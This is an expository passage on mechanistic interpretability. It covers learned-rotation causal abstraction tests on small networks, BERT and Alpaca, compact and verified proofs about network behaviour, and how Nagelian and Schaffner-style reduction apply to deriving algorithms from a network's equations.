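In the "and" network, one can read the angle off the weights. Rotating a trained layer of 16 neurons involves 120 independent angles, and nobody knows the right ones in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find them with distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation by gradient descent, the same method of small adjustments used to train networks.

The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated axes to assign to each high-level variable. The researcher then draws base and source inputs at random and runs the algorithm with the intervention, to find out what the output ought to be. The network runs on the same inputs up to the chosen layer. If $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the layer's activations on base and source, and $R$ is the current rotation, the intervention replaces $h(b)$ with

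$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h(b) + P_1 R\,h(s)\big).$$

Here $P_1$ keeps only the axes assigned to the variable and $P_0$ keeps the rest. The network completes its calculation from $h'$, and the optimiser adjusts $R$ to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed.

Learning the rotation for the equality network took 502 seconds, while trying every way to divide up its neurons would have taken an estimated 600 million seconds, or 19 years. An earlier method tried only groups of neighbouring neurons and reached just 60 per cent for the algorithm with both equalities.

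The optimiser's goal is to make the network behave like the algorithm, so it might create the agreement it is meant to detect. A control tested this by running the search on networks with random weights, which scored only 50 per cent on the task. In small networks, the rotation could not raise interchange accuracy above chance. When the hidden layer was many times larger than the input, however, accuracy rose because the optimiser had a lot of random structure to choose from. The control therefore eases the concern for the 16-neuron network but makes it more serious for large language models.

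### Equality and sentence tasks

For the equality network, the search used 640,000 examples for training and another 19,200 for testing. With the same number of axes, the score was perfect in the first layer but only 57 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third, presumably because the network had by then combined the two equalities into an answer. In a network with 32 neurons per layer, the best first-layer score was 99 per cent.

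A rival algorithm keeps the identity of the first object and leaves all comparisons to the final step. It solves the task equally well, but its score on the intervention test never exceeded 55 per cent. The intervention test could therefore distinguish two algorithms that no test of inputs and outputs alone could tell apart.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Another algorithm computes only the first equality before the final step, and its best score in the 16-neuron layer was 90 per cent. But dropping $B_2$ from the algorithm with two equalities gives this same algorithm. If both searches examined the same network, as they appear to have done, the rotation that scored 100 per cent for both equalities should have scored about 100 per cent here too, so the optimiser seems to have failed to find it.

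Two studies from 2020 used interchange interventions on language models. Vig and colleagues examined gender bias. Geiger, Richardson and Potts examined natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and released a benchmark for it. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues showed that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interchange interventions on matched variables have equivalent effects. This early work on causal abstraction looked for variables in separate groups of neurons.

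Geiger, Wu and colleagues returned to the 2020 benchmark using learned rotations. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, and about half the pairs contain a negation, which reverses the answer. "The people are playing sitars" entails that they are playing instruments, but "the people are not playing sitars" does not entail that they are not playing instruments. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation. If there is a negation, the algorithm reverses the value of the entailment variable.

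The network was BERT, which has 12 layers, and the search covered the 768 activations at the single position from which BERT gives its answer. With 256 axes for each variable, accuracy was 67 per cent in the seventh layer, 100 per cent in the ninth and 86 per cent in the eleventh. Replacing the rotation with the closest matching of variables to individual neurons reduced accuracy to 51 per cent, about chance. The paper also lists nine scores for a search over groups of neurons, but they are identical to those for the equality network. That looks like a copying error, so the 51 per cent is the safer comparison.

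### Prices in a language model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They did not train the model themselves or fine-tune it for the task. The prompt gave Alpaca two amounts and an item's price, and told it to say yes if the price was between the amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

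They compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly. The last column gives the approximate score when a random rotation replaces the learned one.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
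| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In one trial, the base prompt is a question about whether $1.50 is between $2.50 and $7.50, so the correct answer is no. The source prompt is the same question about $9.50 and a range of $3.50 to $8.50. The source price is above its lower bound, so the intervention makes the algorithm treat the base price as above its lower bound too. Since $1.50 is also below $7.50, the algorithm now answers yes. If the researchers have found the right subspace, copying its activations from source to base should make Alpaca answer yes as well.

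A layer of Alpaca has 4,096 activations at each word or piece of a word, so the rotation is a matrix with 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They also extended the method so that the optimiser sets the number of axes for each variable, which came to 5 to 10 per cent of the space. They searched seven layers at every position from the price onwards, repeated each search with three random starting points and reported the best result. The published scores are therefore the best of many attempts, but the rejected algorithms had the same advantage. With 1,000 test examples, each score has a margin of error of roughly two or three percentage points, far less than the gap between the two better algorithms and the other two.

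The two algorithms with the better scores are compatible. Dropping the upper-bound variable turns the second algorithm in the table into the first, so a network that implements the second also implements the first. The score of 0.86 is probably lower because fitting two variables at once is difficult, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

Wu and colleagues point out that task performance limits the score, since all four algorithms are always right, whereas Alpaca is wrong in 15 per cent of cases even when nobody intervenes. But these mistakes cannot explain the whole shortfall, because the score for two variables rose only from 0.86 to 0.88 when the researchers tested just the prompts that Alpaca answered correctly. Some of the remaining 12 per cent must have another source, such as an imperfect rotation or a process that the algorithm describes only roughly. On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the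 score was 0.71, which the researchers take as a sign that the model used the same mechanism there and narrowly missed the answer.

They used controls to test whether a large optimiser could find structure that isn't there. At one position in the tenth layer, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the score for two variables from 0.83 to 0.53. They also ran the search on a model with Alpaca's architecture and random weights, which could not do the task. Its scores ranged from 0 to 69 per cent, depending on the position, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66 per cent. In that model, the optimiser found subspaces that made "yes" or "no" more likely but did not distinguish between them. It could also find subspaces that favoured "dog" and "give" instead.

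Alpaca is now an old and weak model, but researchers have since applied the same approach much more widely. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that by 2025, studies of language models had looked for linearly encoded variables in arithmetic, factual recall, syntax, sentiment and the tracking of which property belongs to which object.

### What "verified" means

When researchers say they have verified an abstraction map, they usually mean that the network and the algorithm gave the same output on most of the interchange interventions they sampled. They also chose the distribution the inputs came from.

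Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a hand-made equality network that is small enough to check completely. Each input consists of four shapes, each of one of three kinds, so there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. They provide a program that goes through them all. The price task allows about 250 million prompts, if amounts are in whole cents, and more than $6 \times 10^{16}$ pairs of prompts, of which the test used 1,000.

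Wu and colleagues write that a score of 100 per cent would show that they had found a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. This holds if the score is an average over all the interventions the definition covers. A perfect score on a random sample of 1,000 would still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A low score is less conclusive, because the optimiser may have missed a good rotation, the model's encoding may be non-linear, or nobody may have thought of the right algorithm.

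Interchange intervention accuracy also tests less than the equation for an exact transformation requires, because it compares only outputs, while the equation compares complete states. This makes little difference for the equality algorithm, where changing $B_1$ affects only the answer. In an algorithm with a longer chain of steps, an intervention on an early variable should also change the later ones, but the network could reach the right output without those intermediate changes.

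The choice of inputs also affects the score. Wu and colleagues tried several models on tasks in mathematics, logic and programming but found few that the models could do well, so they used a task about prices. They kept only price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower or wider ones. An algorithm that always gives the right answer could not match Alpaca closely on the excluded prompts, because it would not reproduce Alpaca's mistakes.

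## Deriving an algorithm from a network's equations

Testing a sample of interventions doesn't show what would happen under the rest. Deriving the algorithm's laws from the network's equations would settle that, and Nagel also required a derivation for reduction. Geiger, Harding and Icard's hand-made equality network is small enough to work through in full. They give the map between the network and the algorithm and state that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, but they leave the reader to check this.

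### The premises

The first layer computes $h_1$ to $h_4$ from the inputs. As before, $d_1$ stands for $h_1 + h_2$ and $d_2$ for $h_3 + h_4$. The second layer has four neurons, with the activations

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1), \quad d_1, \quad d_2.$$

The first two add up to $|d_1 - d_2|$, which gives the formula for the output that appeared earlier:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99(d_1 + d_2)\big).$$

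Geiger, Harding and Icard print the weights of $d_1$ and $d_2$ in this formula as +0.99. That can't be right, because when both pairs differ, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1 and the output would be 1.98, which means no, although the correct answer is yes. With the minus signs from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the output is zero, as it should be.

The algorithm has three laws. If square brackets stand for 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false, the laws are

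$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2].$$

None of these letters appears in the network's equations, so the derivation needs bridge laws:

| Term of the algorithm | Bridge law |
|---|---|
| The four objects | $A_i = x_i$ |
| The first pair matches | $B_1 = [h_1 = h_2]$ |
| The second pair matches | $B_2 = [h_3 = h_4]$ |
| The answer is yes | $C = [y \le 0]$ |

The last premise is that every input is 0 or 1.

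### Deriving the three laws

If $x_1 = x_2$, then $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ are both zero, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero, and the bridge law gives $B_1 = 1$. If $x_1 \ne x_2$, one difference is 1 and the other is −1. ReLU keeps the 1 and turns the −1 into zero, so $h_1 \ne h_2$ and $B_1 = 0$. Therefore $B_1 = [x_1 = x_2]$, and replacing each $x$ with its $A$ gives the law for $B_1$. The same steps with $x_3$ and $x_4$ give the law for $B_2$.

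The argument also shows that $(h_1, h_2)$ can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). If $B_1 = 1$, the pair is (0, 0) and $d_1 = 0$. If $B_1 = 0$, it is one of the other two and $d_1 = 1$. So $d_1 = 1 - B_1$, and likewise $d_2 = 1 - B_2$. That leaves four cases for the law about the answer:

| $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Sum before the last ReLU | $y$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
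| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

$C$ is 1 in exactly the rows where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal, which is the law $C = [B_1 = B_2]$.

The derivation satisfies connectability and derivability. Like Nagel's derivation of the gas law, it also assumes something about the particular case, here that the inputs are binary. For non-binary inputs, the laws for $B_1$ and $B_2$ still hold, but the law for $C$ can fail.

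An error in a bridge law can make the derived algorithm wrong, just as an error in a weight can. For their larger network, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count the answer as "true" when one output neuron exceeds another. Their formula makes that neuron positive when only one of the two pairs matches. Taken literally, their map would therefore yield the opposite law, $C = [B_1 \ne B_2]$. They say that their program for checking every case verifies the abstraction, so this is probably an error in the written paper.

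### Laws that hold under intervention

So far the derivation covers only what happens when the network runs normally, and a causal abstraction needs more than that.

Suppose someone holds $h_1$ and $h_2$ at 1 and 0, whatever the first two inputs are. The equations for $h_1$ and $h_2$ no longer apply, but all the others do. The law for $B_2$ still follows, because its derivation used only the equations for $h_3$ and $h_4$. The law for $C$ also follows, because its derivation used the second layer, the output neuron and the fact that each hidden pair has one of its three possible values, and holding the first pair at (1, 0) changes none of these. In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets $B_1$ to 0 and leaves the laws for $B_2$ and $C$ unchanged. The two models must therefore have the same value of $B_2$ and give the same answer.

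Holding the pair at (0, 1) also corresponds to setting $B_1$ to 0. The two operations have the same effect because everything after the first layer depends on $h_1$ and $h_2$ only through their sum. This is the condition for merging values safely, and the number-comparing network in the last section did not meet it.

The same reasoning covers every combination. There are 16 inputs, and we can leave each hidden pair alone or hold it at one of its three values, which makes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 cases. All of them reduce to the four rows of the table, so we don't have to run the network 256 times.

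The derivation also shows why the map has to leave out the state (1, 1), which no input produces. In that state the bridge law gives $B_1 = 1$ but $d_1$ is 2, so the step from $B_1 = 1$ to $d_1 = 0$ fails. The network and the algorithm then disagree when the second pair matches, as the last section described. They also disagree when the second pair differs, because the network's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2.97) = 0$, which means yes, and the algorithm's output is no. In both cases the network gives the output it would give if the first pair differed.

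Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of constructive abstraction excludes such cases because it covers only values that some input produces. The bridge law $B_1 = [h_1 = h_2]$ therefore applies only when $(h_1, h_2)$ is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1).

A different bridge law would make the rider unnecessary in this case. If $B_1 = [h_1 + h_2 = 0]$, then (1, 1) counts as a pair that differs, and the algorithm agrees with the network again. The two bridge laws agree on every value an input can produce, so all three of the algorithm's laws follow from either one. Neither running the network on inputs nor any interchange intervention could distinguish them. Only the artificial state (1, 1) does, which suggests that a successful derivation leaves some freedom in the choice of bridge law.

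### What needs a bridge law

Someone who only wants to know when the network outputs yes doesn't need most of this. The equations entail that $y = 0$ if and only if $[x_1 = x_2] = [x_3 = x_4]$, a law about only the inputs and output. If people already agree on what the inputs and output stand for, the two descriptions share a vocabulary, and Nagel would call the reduction homogeneous. We could also find the law by running the network on all sixteen inputs.

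The algorithm also implies that the network computes whether each pair matches before it produces its answer, and that changing one of these results would change the answer in a particular way. The circuit with the variables $D_1$ and $D_2$ in the last section gives the same answers without a variable for the second pair, so we need laws about intermediate variables to say which algorithm describes the network. We need the map only for these laws, because they use terms that the network's equations lack.

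When every weight is known, we can always run the network on a given input, so a derivation can't improve our prediction of the output. It can still describe many inputs and interventions together, as well as what happens between input and output. Covering many cases together is a small gain for a network with only sixteen possible inputs, but when there are more inputs than anyone could run, a derivation may be the only way to establish a claim about all of them.

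### Proof against sampling

A derived law covers every case in its domain, whereas a sample is incomplete and may also be drawn from the wrong cases. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how much this can matter for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.

One paper describes a method that starts with a whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit's output stays close to the full network's. It compares two ways of checking this. The first runs the circuit and the network on sampled inputs. The second joins them into one larger network with a shared input and uses a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. The verifier must prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance for every input in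 a small region around the samples.

On four image data sets, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the circuits found with the verifier did, but the method guarantees this because the search keeps only circuits that pass verification. The low rates for sampling and the small difference in size are more informative. On one set of handwritten digits, making the agreement reliable took only a modest increase, from about 13 neurons in the sampled circuits to about 16 in the certified ones.

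Certification took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took less than a second, even though these were small vision networks of the kind used in verification contests. The guarantees cover only the chosen neighbourhoods, not all possible images. A circuit is part of the network and is described in the same terms, so these proofs involve no bridge laws. They show that some components are enough to produce the behaviour, but not what those components compute.

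### Proofs that use an interpretation

Running a network on every possible input also proves what it does on those inputs. Such a proof requires no understanding of the network, and for most tasks it would be far too long. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove facts about it in fewer steps, which suggests using proof length to measure understanding.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on very small transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

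Each network has one attention head, a component that sets how much each item in the input contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is the record of running that program on one network's weights. Together they prove that the network's accuracy is at least the program's estimate. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

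| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row avoids checking most of the almost 17 million sequences of four numbers because of a mathematical property of attention. A network must give the correct answer for a sequence if it does so for certain simpler ones. These have the same largest number and the same last number as the original, and at most one other number from it.

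The proofs in the last two rows also use the finding that attention rises with size. Because small numbers receive little weight, a proof can handle many of them together using a worst-case assumption. The difference between 70 and 35 per cent comes from a better way of adding worst cases. Suppose one part of the network depends on $x$ and $y$, and another on $y$ and $z$. Minimizing each part separately may use two different values of $y$, which no real input could have. If the second part hardly depends on $z$, we can move most of it into the first part before taking the minimum, which removes much of the error. Seeing where this will work requires knowing the network fairly well.

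Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. When they compared networks under the same strategy, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose weights more closely fit the pattern "larger numbers get more attention". So the tightness of the guarantee does seem to reflect how good an interpretation is, but only loosely. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit to the pattern accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in tightness.

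The main obstacle was noise, because a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the interpretation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

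A compact proof establishes a lower limit on a network's accuracy, so its conclusion concerns only inputs and outputs. The interpretation guides the calculation but is not a premise, so if it is wrong, the calculated limit is lower but still valid. In a Nagelian derivation, a bridge law is a premise, and a false one could make the conclusion false. This makes compact proofs safer than the derivation for the equality network, but it also means that they don't directly establish any law about an algorithm's intermediate variables. They do give indirect evidence, since a good guarantee from a short proof would be surprising if the interpretation were badly wrong.

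### When two interpretations compete

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare interpretations of 100 small networks trained to combine permutations. Given two ways of rearranging five objects, a network has to output the rearrangement that results from doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had proposed two different algorithms for such networks, and each proposal had some support.

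Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third, which combines features of both. To test it, they built an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly. This network is so symmetrical that a single run shows whether it is right on every input. They then calculated how far its scores could differ from those of the real network. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, say, and the difference between the networks could reduce that margin by at most 3, the real network must be right too. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

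The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, but about half the networks received a guarantee near 100 per cent and the rest received zero. Forty-five of the 100 networks turned out on inspection to depart from the proposed algorithm in identifiable ways, and the other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and the proof took 0.75. The time saved is small at this size, but the gap would widen for larger groups of permutations.

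One of the earlier interpretations, in which the network sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets, never gave a guarantee above zero, although it had held up under a series of causal interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm and got qualitatively similar results. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an interpretation but weaker evidence for it, while compact proofs can provide strong evidence for an interpretation but weaker evidence against it. A guarantee of zero may only mean that someone translated a reasonable interpretation into a clumsy proof.

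The result shows that a partial intervention test can favour an algorithm that the network does not use. The interventions did not compare the network with a complete algorithm on every matched change, as an exhaustive check of the equality network does, so the warning applies less to exhaustive tests.

### Larger networks

People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a possible way to avoid this, a general recipe that turns any crosscoder into a proof about the network it was trained on. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations of several layers from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

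The recipe works forward through the layers. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a difference, and $t_l$ the new error the layer introduces. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l.$$

If every layer could double an error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. This is a simplified version of the problem Gross and colleagues met. The recipe gives useful guarantees within a single layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but none for the whole model.

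Part of the new error arises because the recipe follows only the strongest feature at each neuron, even when several features affect it. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for about 30 per cent of the total. Training the crosscoder to avoid overlaps raised this share to 80 per cent but made its reconstruction of the activations about 20 per cent less accurate. Researchers can therefore look for descriptions that make proofs easier, as well as proofs that suit a given description.

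In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) start from a verifier instead. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model using features that people can read. For each layer, they prove a limit on how far the replacement can stray from the original when someone rewords the input. In GPT-2, this limit grows in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger gaps there, so the growth is not simply due to the verifier overestimating the gap.

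Training a replacement with the verifier in mind cut the proven gap in GPT-2's sixth layer by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the twenty strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to GPT-2 itself, which often changes its prediction after a small rewording. They also have to treat each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet track a whole set of inputs through an entire language model. It is not yet possible to derive an algorithm for a language model's behaviour from its weights.

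### Does a derivation explain?

Geiger, Harding and Icard begin with a thought experiment in which scientists can record and alter every detail of a brain's activity. Many philosophers and psychologists have argued that these scientists would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers already have this kind of access to neural networks and can calculate any output. Whether deriving an algorithm from a network's equations offers more than calculating its outputs depends on what counts as an explanation.

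In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the classic statement of the deductive view, which holds that to explain something is to deduce it from true premises that include a law. Nagel held a similar view. Philosophers have since raised objections to this view, and the equality network illustrates each of the best-known objections.

Wesley Salmon imagined a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. We can deduce that he won't from the law that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. The derivation for the network similarly uses the weight of 0.99, although any weight from 0 up to but not including 1 would give the same answers for binary inputs. At 0, the second-layer neurons that carry $d_1$ and $d_2$ contribute nothing. The derivation is valid, but part of it is irrelevant to the result, like the pills. A better explanation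 would be that the answer depends only on $|d_1 - d_2|$.

Another objection is that a deduction can run in the opposite direction to an explanation. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the position of the sun. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the sun's position, but the shadow does not explain the height. The algorithm's law for the answer can be rearranged in the same way. If $C = [B_1 = B_2]$, then $B_1 = [B_2 = C]$. We can therefore deduce whether the first pair matches from the answer and whether the second pair matches, but the answer does not make the first pair match.

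The laws about interventions help give the derivation a direction. Setting $B_1$ to a new value changes $C$, but setting $C$ to a new value does not change $B_1$. Both facts follow from the network's equations when we read each equation as specifying what determines a neuron's value. The direction comes from this causal reading of the premises, not from the logic. This agrees with van Riel's view that a reduction explains because of what happens in the world that the theories describe.

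Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out a difficulty with their own account of how laws are explained. Kepler's laws follow from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, but this derivation doesn't explain them. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say in general what separates such derivations from good explanations. A list of the network's sixteen inputs and outputs has much the same defect, because the input-output law follows from it only because the list already contains every instance of the law.

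Proof length partly answers this. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to score an explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. The list scores badly because it grows with the number of inputs. Idle premises also tend to make a proof longer. But length has no bearing on direction, since deducing $B_1$ from $C$ takes no more steps than deducing $C$ from $B_1$. A short proof can also add little understanding. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights into the networks, which they had already interpreted by other means.

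Geiger, Harding and Icard instead use a causal account, on which an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and gives us some control. The derivation for the equality network meets this standard once we leave out the idle weights. It shows that the answer depends only on whether the objects in each pair match. A patient reader could work this out for the inputs from the sixteen-row list, but the list has no entries for what would happen if someone changed $h_1$.

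## Corrected theories and approximate abstractions

The algorithm's law for the answer can fail when the equality network's inputs are not just 0s and 1s. The law then does not follow from the network's equations, since true premises cannot entail a false conclusion. Most theories that scientists hope to reduce have the same defect. Van Basshuysen (2014) remarks in *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence* that hardly any scientific theory has laws that all follow from the laws of another, and that one can normally find only an approximation.

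### Deriving a corrected theory

In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed reducing such a theory by deriving a corrected version of it. The corrected theory must follow strictly from the reducing theory and the bridge laws, and it must be strongly analogous to the original. The derivation is therefore exact, and only the match between the corrected theory and the original can be inexact.

Endicott's *Reinforcing the Three ‘R’s* retells Schaffner's example from genetics. Until the late 1950s, geneticists typically defined the gene in three ways at once. It was the smallest part of a chromosome that could mutate, the smallest part that could change places with its counterpart on a matching chromosome, and the part responsible for a unit of character. The units of mutation and exchange turned out to be shorter stretches of DNA than the unit of function. Geneticists gave the three units separate names,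 and only the unit of function, the cistron, plays roughly the role of Mendel's gene. So a revised theory of heredity follows from molecular genetics, rather than Mendel's own.

Some theories are too wrong to correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the phlogiston theory, which the oxygen theory of combustion replaced. In 1977 Schaffner extended his model to such cases. A replacement need not yield anything like the old theory's laws, but it must account better for the experimental results associated with them. His model of 1977 and 1993 is therefore a continuum, in which a strong analogy between the original and corrected theories justifies keeping the things the original described, and a weak one justifies dropping them.

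Clifford Hooker (1981) kept the derivation and the continuum but required scientists to build the corrected theory entirely within the reducing theory. They must then argue that it resembles the old theory closely enough for a reduction. Paul Churchland had made a similar demand in 1979, when he called the derived laws an "equipotent image" of the old theory. Unlike Schaffner, Hooker and Churchland do not allow the corrected theory to keep any of the old theory's vocabulary.

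Endicott thinks this restriction achieves little. Competing accounts share some of its claimed advantages. The restriction also seems to conflict with the way neighbouring sciences develop together. Neuroscientists use psychological criteria to identify brain structures, and cognitive scientists use findings about the brain to guide their theories, so a corrected theory may take its terms from both fields. The restriction also rules out reductions that rely partly on the old theory's concepts.

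Endicott also objects, in a way that applies to Schaffner, that if similarity decides a theory's place on the continuum, then a theory that resembles nothing derivable from physics ought to be replaced. But some useful theories are like this, because their kinds, such as monetary exchange, cut across physical kinds. He would instead look at how the two theories' terms are connected, and would keep a theory whose individual objects and events are also objects and events of the more basic theory. Agreement in output is likewise only one kind of similarity between a network and an algorithm.

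### The generalized model, step by step

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues developed Schaffner's idea into the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model. As Tešić describes it, a reduction has three steps:

1. Add auxiliary assumptions and boundary conditions to the reducing theory, and derive a restricted version of it.
2. Use bridge laws to replace terms in the restricted version. The result is the corrected theory.
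3. Show that each law of the corrected theory is strongly analogous to the corresponding law of the original.

In Nagel's gas example, the first step gives the mechanical equation for $PV$ and the second gives the gas law. The last step is trivial because the corrected law is the same as the original.

To rule out trivial reductions, the reduced theory must not follow from the auxiliary assumptions alone, and those assumptions must not be foreign to the concepts of the reducing theory. Two more conditions make "strongly analogous" less vague. The corrected theory must share all the essential terms of the original, and it must be at least as empirically adequate. Van der Waals' law seems to meet both conditions, since it keeps pressure, volume and temperature and fits real gases better than the ideal gas law.

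van Basshuysen sees no substantive difference between this model and Schaffner's of 1974, or even Nagel's own view of 1970. If he is right, a corrected law for a network would count as a reduction in Nagel's later sense as well, provided the bridge laws are sound.

### Objects that are almost the same

Let the four objects in the equality task be any real numbers between 0 and 1, and leave the algorithm as it was.

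For any two numbers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = |x_1 - x_2|$. So $d_1$ and $d_2$, which could only be 0 or 1 before, now measure how much the objects in each pair differ.Write $a$ for the larger of the two differences and $b$ for the smaller. The rest of the network is unchanged, so it answers yes when $|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99(d_1 + d_2)$ is zero or less, which means

$$a - b \le 0.99(a + b), \quad\text{or}\quad 0.01a \le 1.99b, \quad\text{or}\quad a \le 199b.$$

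If both pairs match, $a$ and $b$ are both zero and the network outputs yes. If only one pair matches, $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so the network outputs no. The algorithm gives the same outputs in both cases. If both pairs differ, the algorithm always outputs yes, but the network does so only if the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller. For example, when $a = 1$ and $b = 0.004$, the expression is $0.996 - 0.99396 = 0.00204$, and the network outputs no.

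| | Law for the answer |
|---|---|
| Original | $C = [B_1 = B_2]$ |
| Corrected | $C = [\max(d_1, d_2) \le 199\min(d_1, d_2)]$ |
| They disagree when | $0 < 199\min(d_1, d_2) < \max(d_1, d_2)$ |

On a graph of $d_1$ against $d_2$, the exceptions fill two thin wedges, one along each axis. The wedges exclude the axes themselves, because at least one pair matches exactly there.

The weight of 0.99 did not affect the outputs for binary inputs, but here it sets the size of the wedges. If the weight is $w$, the largest ratio at which the network still outputs yes is $(1 + w)/(1 - w)$. Raising the weight to 0.999 increases this ratio from 199 to 1,999. No weight below 1 removes all the exceptions, and at exactly 1 the network outputs yes for every input, even when only one pair matches. The original law is therefore a limit that networks of this design can approach but not reach.

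The corrected law also holds under intervention. One algorithm computes the two differences, $D_1 = |A_1 - A_2|$ and $D_2 = |A_3 - A_4|$, as intermediate variables and answers yes when the larger is at most 199 times the smaller. The bridge laws are $D_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $D_2 = h_3 + h_4$. Everything after the first layer depends only on these two sums, so the algorithm agrees with the network when someone sets the hidden neurons to any nonnegative values.

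The original algorithm fails this test because $B_1$ has only two values. Suppose the second pair differs by 0.004. Holding $h_1$ and $h_2$ at 1 and 0 sets $B_1$ to 0, and so does holding them at 0.001 and 0. But the network answers no in the first case, where the ratio is 250, and yes in the second, where it is 4. The original algorithm gives every unequal pair the same value, although the later layers treat these pairs differently depending on how much they differ.

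One can write the corrected law in Hooker's way, using only the network's own terms:

$$|h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4| \le 0.99(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4).$$

This is exact, but someone who didn't already know the task would probably not guess that it has anything to do with sameness. One can instead keep the algorithm's terms and say that the answer is yes if the pairs are alike, unless both differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. This version makes it much easier to see what the network gets right and what the exceptions have in common, which gives some support to Endicott's point about the old theory's concepts.

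The corrected law meets the condition about essential terms, because it still represents sameness, as a difference of zero. On Schaffner's continuum, the example is therefore closer to the revised gene than to phlogiston. The corrected law is at least as adequate as the original if the algorithm is supposed to describe the network's answers, but not if it is supposed to describe the right answers. Physicists correcting the gas law don't have to choose what it should describe, because it only has to fit the behaviour of gases.

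Auxiliary assumptions can also restore the original law. If every object is a number with at most two decimal places, the smallest possible difference is 0.01 and the largest is 1. The ratio then never exceeds 100, so the original law has no exceptions, although it would have some if three decimal places were allowed.

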